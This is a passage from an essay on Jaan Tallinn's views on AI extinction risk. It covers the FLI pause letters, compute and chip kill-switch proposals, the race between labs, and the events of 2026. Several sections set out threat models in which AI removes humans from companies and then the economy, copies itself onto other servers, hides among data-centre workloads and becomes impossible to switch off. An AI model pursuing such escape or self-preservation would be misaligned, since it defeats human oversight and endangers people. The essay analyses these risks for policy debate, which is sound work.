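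The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied within days, in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that present harms were deeply concerning and that work on one problem does not exclude work on the other. That is a fair answer for an organisation that had backed European rules on AI, but it describes Tallinn less well. In 2026 he said that campaigners should not dismiss other problems, but should say what they are actually worried about, because solving related problems will not save anyone from that one.

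Mitchell also said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The letter had not named a compute threshold, but FLI answered that most researchers accept total compute as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold.

Critics also complained that a pause would let other countries catch up. FLI answered that six months was too short for that, but conceded that it was also too short for the reforms the signatories wanted. It hoped a pause would help build the political will for those reforms.

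Nathan Labenz, interviewing Tallinn on The Cognitive Revolution, pressed him on what would make him comfortable ending a pause. Tallinn named no condition. He didn't ask for zero risk, since a comet could also kill everyone, and he hoped developers could replace blind training runs with ones they test at every stage. Labenz then raised the objection that there was little point in buying time because campaigners offered no path to safety. Tallinn replied by comparing humanity to a cancer patient whose prognosis is bad but not hopeless, and whose life after a cure could be unimaginably good. The comparison gives a reason to look for a way to make AI safe, but it doesn't show that a six-month pause would help to find one.

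### What followed

The companies did not pause. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter*, for FLI, that if anything they had sped up. Their leaders were more willing to acknowledge the danger than to stop. In May 2023, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not ask them to stop anything.

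Tallinn nevertheless thought the letter had worked as a test of opinion. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), he called the response "mindblowing" and said people wanted regulation even more than he had realised.

Governments did become more active. Aguirre lists President Biden's executive order on AI, a declaration by 28 countries at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, and the EU's AI Act. It is hard to say how much credit FLI can take for this, and the EU had been working on its law since 2021. Tallinn gave most of the credit to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had made it easier to find politicians who understood the problem. He expected each new release to leave civilisation with less time but strengthen people's resolve to act.

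FLI tried again in October 2025 with a statement on superintelligence. The signatories called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports doing so. The research non-profit Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the Republican strategist Steve Bannon. The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports FLI's own polling, in which 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

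Tallinn describes the 2023 and 2025 letters as the two that FLI itself initiated. In 2023 FLI called for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. In 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence and set no time limit, so the argument for six months no longer applied. The newer demand is easier to support but harder to enforce. If developers learn what a model can do only after training it, as Tallinn argues, a government cannot ban superintelligence directly and would have to limit something it can measure before training.

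### Limits on compute, and safeguards in hardware

Tallinn usually proposes regulating computing power. He told Palladium in 2019 that algorithms are very hard to regulate, whereas large concentrations of processors are hard to hide because satellites can observe the energy they use. He then wanted governments only to prepare, so that they could regulate compute as they do nuclear material if things got out of hand. By 2023 he wanted regulation to start with compute. Enriching uranium takes a lot of energy in a few visible places, but the material is much harder to track once it spreads. Similarly, only a few companies could afford to pre-train the largest models, but anyone might copy a finished one.

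Such limits would probably weaken with time. Tallinn quotes Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which says that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by a point or two every couple of years. In April 2023 he counted three leading groups and guessed off the cuff that about a dozen could train a successor to GPT-4 within two years.

He also wants controls inside the chips. Synthetic biologists sometimes make an organism depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, so that it dies if it escapes. Tallinn suggested a similar safeguard for AI chips. A protected part of each chip would need a steady supply of cryptographically signed tokens, and would switch off the rest of the chip if the supply stopped. Whoever issued the tokens could then halt a training run from outside, whatever the model was doing. Tallinn called this only a high-level sketch and wasn't sure graphics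 chips had such a protected part. He didn't say who should control the signing keys.

The off switch was one of six priorities he listed in 2024. The others were certified data centres for the most capable models, limits on how fast an AI may run, liability laws that put the cost on whoever can most easily fix the fault, labels on AI output, and committees with veto power. He justified the speed limit by saying that an AI might think a million times faster than people, who would be like plants to it. He also mentioned another possible constraint, a British research programme in which an AI would have to prove that its plans are safe and a much simpler program would check the proof.

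None of the six priorities is safety research, which Tallinn had funded for more than a decade. He told Manifold that such research had turned out to be a "double-edged sword", because people who understand a model better can also make it cheaper or more capable. In 2023 he had named this kind of research as one of the best uses of a pause. A year later he was moving his support towards legislation and groups trying to build mathematical constraints on AI.

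## The 2026 warnings about the race and about AI that no longer needs people

By 2026 Tallinn had a short version of his message that he said he kept repeating: "no self-sustaining AI, please". He explained it in Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, released in May, beginning with a disclaimer that nobody knows how the future will unfold. By self-sustaining AI he means AI that can build its own infrastructure and improve itself without help from people.

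### How people could lose control

In 2023 Tallinn had said that decisions about AI development were the most dangerous ones to delegate to AI. He now described how a company might come to delegate all of them. He told Hsu that self-improving AI is hard to imagine, and suggested imagining a self-improving AI company instead. The company automates one job after another. The people who remain slow it down, so it removes them too, and eventually it replaces the chief executive. It then has no employees but continues to develop AI. Managers could make each of these decisions for ordinary business reasons, without any AI rebelling or escaping.

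Tallinn then extended the story to the whole economy, which gradually turns from serving people to serving AI. Robots build the data centres, and other robots replace the soldiers and police who enforce the law, so people may no longer be able to stop the construction. Data centres take land from farms, because AI has no use for agriculture or healthcare. Tallinn thinks this could reinforce itself, because people without jobs matter less to the economy, which makes it more worthwhile to replace the rest. Eventually people might starve. A capable enough AI might not even need an economy. Tallinn said that grass grows without one, and that people don't trade with ants or rabbits.

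The doubtful step is from a company without employees to an economy without human customers. A company with no staff can still have shareholders, who can tell it what to make or when to stop. If people own the machines, they receive the income and will spend some of it on food. So human customers would disappear only if the owners lost control as well as the workers. Tallinn's robot armies partly explain how that could happen, because property means little if its owner can't enforce it. But he didn't explain why the robots would stop obeying their owners. For that he needs his earlier argument that developers can't be sure of a model's motives.

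Tallinn said his own story was "probably not very likely" because it had too many steps, and that almost any added detail makes a scenario less likely. He told it because it was fairly easy to understand. A story with four steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the last, has a 24% chance overall. The danger could still be greater, because there may be other routes to the same end. Three independent routes at 24% each would give a 56% chance that at least one happens. Tallinn left room for an event outside the economy, as COVID was, to make AI self-sustaining by a shortcut. He also thought that an AI barely able to sustain itself might be tempted to act, and that events could then differ a good deal from what theorists of superintelligence predict. He put no probabilities on these routes, so it is hard to say how much they add to the danger.

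### Pulling the plug

Tallinn responded to the common objection that anyone can switch a computer off by saying that people "kind of pulled the plug on COVID" and it is still going. He accepts that people can switch AI off today, because it can't yet maintain its own infrastructure. But he worries that companies have an economic reason to remove people from that work, which would also remove people's ability to switch AI off.

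This would be harder for an AI than the comparison with COVID suggests. A virus needs only a host, and there are billions. An AI that had copied itself onto other people's servers would still need somebody to run the power stations and replace broken chips. Hsu suggested that escaped AIs might run unnoticed among the legitimate work in data centres. Even there, they would depend on people as much as any other program does. To do without people, AI would need robots, mines and chip factories, which take time to build and are difficult to hide.

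People therefore have longer to shut AI down than the comparison implies, if they are willing to. Being willing may be the harder part, because a government might hesitate to shut AI down if hospitals and banks came to rely on it, even when the government physically could.

### The race between companies

Tallinn blames competition for pushing companies in this direction. In 2011 he warned Karnofsky that rival groups would be under pressure to stop waiting for humans. In 2026 he told Manifold that the leading companies were in a cutthroat race. Until that spring, a company with a capable new model had to release it as soon as possible to bring in the revenue and investment it needed to keep going. Companies also wanted to use each model to speed up work on the next.

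A company can't solve this by stopping alone, because the others would continue without it. Tallinn said that Demis Hassabis once planned to build up a comfortable lead at DeepMind, then stop and use it to make AI safer. The plan failed after OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and xAI. Talent and ideas move between the companies, so none of them stays far ahead. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, also wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace.

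RogerDearnaley illustrated the problem with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic drops out, the chance of things going badly doubles from 20% to 40%. This is a good reason to stay in the race only if Anthropic is the safer developer. Every lab can believe that about itself, and if they all do, they will all keep racing even though everyone would be safer if they slowed down together.

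Tallinn thought he had seen the first serious exception that spring, when Anthropic held back a model called Mythos. The company was acting against its own incentives, and he hoped this would lead to slower and more deliberate progress elsewhere. In September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), and the companies wanted the government to make the slowdown binding on everyone. That is what one would expect if Tallinn is right about the race, because companies that can't stop alone may be sincere in asking somebody to stop them all.

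### The four players

Tallinn said that if he were designing a tabletop exercise about AI, it would have four players. One is the AI companies, which have little free will because they must keep releasing the best model. Another is the US government, which is the most powerful player but is "deeply conflicted" because almost all of its economic and competitive advantage comes from those companies.

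The Chinese government is the third player, and Tallinn called it a bit of a joker. It says reasonable, adult things about AI, but he finds it hard to know what lies behind them. He leaves Chinese AI companies off the list. Hsu, who had just visited researchers in Beijing and Shenzhen, thought the government could restrain its companies fairly easily if its leaders came to believe in the danger.

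The rest of the world has most of the people and economic resources, but Tallinn said it was "asleep at the wheel". Its governments saw AI as an electronic service from America and didn't realise that others were about to decide their future. He thought this would change quickly if they became as alarmed as Denmark was by American threats to annex Greenland. He didn't say what they should demand, or what they could withhold from the United States to get it.

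His description of Washington was out of date within weeks. Parekh recounts that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's as well. It was evidently willing to overrule the companies when it saw a reason to. But neither Washington nor Beijing took up Amodei's call in September.

Tallinn's reason for hope is that people have resisted this kind of pressure before. Companies could presumably have made money from human cloning, but it hardly happened, and governments worked hard to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. He admits that these cases were in some ways easier. Cloning in particular never offered anything like the profits or military advantage that governments and investors expect from AI.

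### A trillion dollars against a billion

Tallinn put spending on AI infrastructure, including energy, at roughly $1 trillion a year. He was "pretty certain" that the world spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety. Hsu calculated the ratio as 1,000 to 1, and Tallinn said it was probably higher.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the trillion pays for data centres used to answer customers' questions as well as to train models. If a fifth of it went into developing new models, the ratio would be 200 to 1. The safety figure also depends on what counts as safety work, as Tallinn said himself. Amodei wrote in his September essay that Anthropic had always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to the risks of AI. A lab with a $20 billion research budget would reach Tallinn's limit alone if it counted 5% of that budget as safety work.

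Comparing spending also exaggerates the difference in effort, because chips are expensive and much safety research consists of people thinking. An advertisement on the same Manifold episode offered $500,000 a year for an engineer to work on alignment, which means getting AI to do what people intend. At that salary, $1 billion would employ 2,000 people for a year, with nothing left for computing.

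Tallinn's broader point holds even with $5 billion for safety and only $200 billion for development, because development would still get 40 times as much. This doesn't mean that more money for safety research would fix the problem, and Tallinn had begun to move his support towards legislation by 2024.

### "But China"

The usual objection to stopping is that China would carry on. In 2023 Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that China was racing less than the American labs. In 2026 he raised the objection himself. He agreed that a pause needs international coordination, but said that Chinese officials claim to be open to it and that nobody should assume they can't be persuaded.

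Amodei writes, in the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the United States stopped alone for a year, it could lose its lead. This doesn't refute what Tallinn said in 2023 about how hard China was racing, because a country can stay close by copying. RogerDearnaley thinks that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because American labs made it harder to distil their models, or train new models on their answers. If so, an American pause would slow China down too, but one commenter's impression is weak evidence. Hsu also found Chinese researchers less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming. That fits Tallinn's answer, but they would be harder to persuade that AGI is dangerous.

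Amodei and Tallinn draw different conclusions from the short lead. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, is closer to Tallinn. He supported the report and mostly defers to its authors on timing. Writing for the group, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, the United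 States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

An agreement would also need a way to catch cheating. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep using current, safe AI. Verification is central to the proposal because the two countries don't trust each other. This seems to be the best answer to the objection, but it doesn't settle whether either government would sign.

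### Investing in the companies he wants to stop

Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* that the round raised $124 million in 2021 and that Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is now worth about $18 billion. In 2023 Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that he invested because an investor has a voice in the company and his money can displace that of investors who don't care about safety. He also tried not to speed the companies up.

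Critics reply that he helps to fund the race. Whether they are right depends largely on what other investors would have done without him. If they were ready to put up the same money, he displaced them and made little difference to Anthropic's speed, but otherwise he helped a new competitor get started. He can't easily show which it was.

Tallinn's own account of DeepMind counts against him here. He says that Hassabis's plan to stop and use the lead failed because more companies, including Anthropic, joined the race. Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that rivals copy its safety practices when those practices help Anthropic recruit, which he calls a "Race to the Top". But he concedes that this works better for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

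Tallinn's influence at Anthropic has also declined. He told Manifold that the company's board had grown, so each stakeholder had less and less say, and that events moved too fast for him to follow from outside San Francisco. He had no direct part in the decision to hold back Mythos. He had turned down a board seat because he thought it would be a conflict of interest and would interfere with his work with groups such as FLI. That protected his independence but gave up the strongest influence an investor can have. Of companies that don't want to do something, he said, "I don't think I can make them to do a thing."

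His stake in Anthropic also gives people reason to question his motives. Dina notes that some critics dismiss the industry's calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead. A halt that left existing models on sale could protect Anthropic's. However, Tallinn had been giving the same warning for about twelve years when he led the company's first funding round, and a halt would also threaten the growth that makes its shares valuable.

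### The BBC interview and Anthropic's delay

In December 2026 Tallinn told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that no government had realised what would happen in the next few years unless it acted. Reports differ on how strongly he put the danger. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026) reports him warning that AI "could" lead to extinction. Dina reports that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if people don't keep AI under their control, while Faisal reports that he expects it if nobody does anything to stop AI from exceeding human control.

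Someone could believe that losing control of AI would mean extinction and still think that losing control is unlikely. Faisal's wording makes the claim a forecast of what happens by default, which is closer to what Tallinn had told Manifold in the spring. He said then that AGI was probably years away, not decades. He wouldn't give an overall probability of doom, for fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he guessed that if he gave up his work on AI risk, "we are probably like 80, 80% doomed or something". One person's work can't account for much of that figure, which he gave offhand and without a calculation.

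Others think trouble could come sooner. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and calls for a pause, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of forecasts that also covers many sceptics.

Tallinn asked for a halt to the training of new models. People could keep using existing ones while governments and researchers studied the risks and prepared better safeguards. Faisal reported that Tallinn thought governments had become more aware of the danger but were "still like nowhere". Tallinn named the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction. He may have meant the events of June.

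That decision and Anthropic's own restraint over Mythos both concerned release, but Tallinn worries most about training. A lab that can't sell a model may still be able to use it to build the next one. Amodei's proposals for legislation go further and would let the government block training and internal use too.

A few days before the interview, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But other research continued, and Lifland estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, perhaps slightly more.

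Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects more from this, and estimates that keeping it up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This estimate isn't independent support for Lifland's, since it uses the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress.

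Like Tallinn, the mathematician Olle Häggström wants the AI race to stop completely. He had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50 km/h. After seeing the 14-day offer, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

A halt would do more than any of these measures, but governments would have to decide what counts as training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that same week against limiting only how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Dina reports that he thinks labs would respond with more reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches skills such as coding, and that this may be riskier. Anthropic also said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations of training compute, the level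 above which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report a training run. A limit set there would have missed those models. Tallinn's halt would also have to cover the later stages of training, which a government may find harder to detect than the huge pre-training runs he has worried about since 2023.
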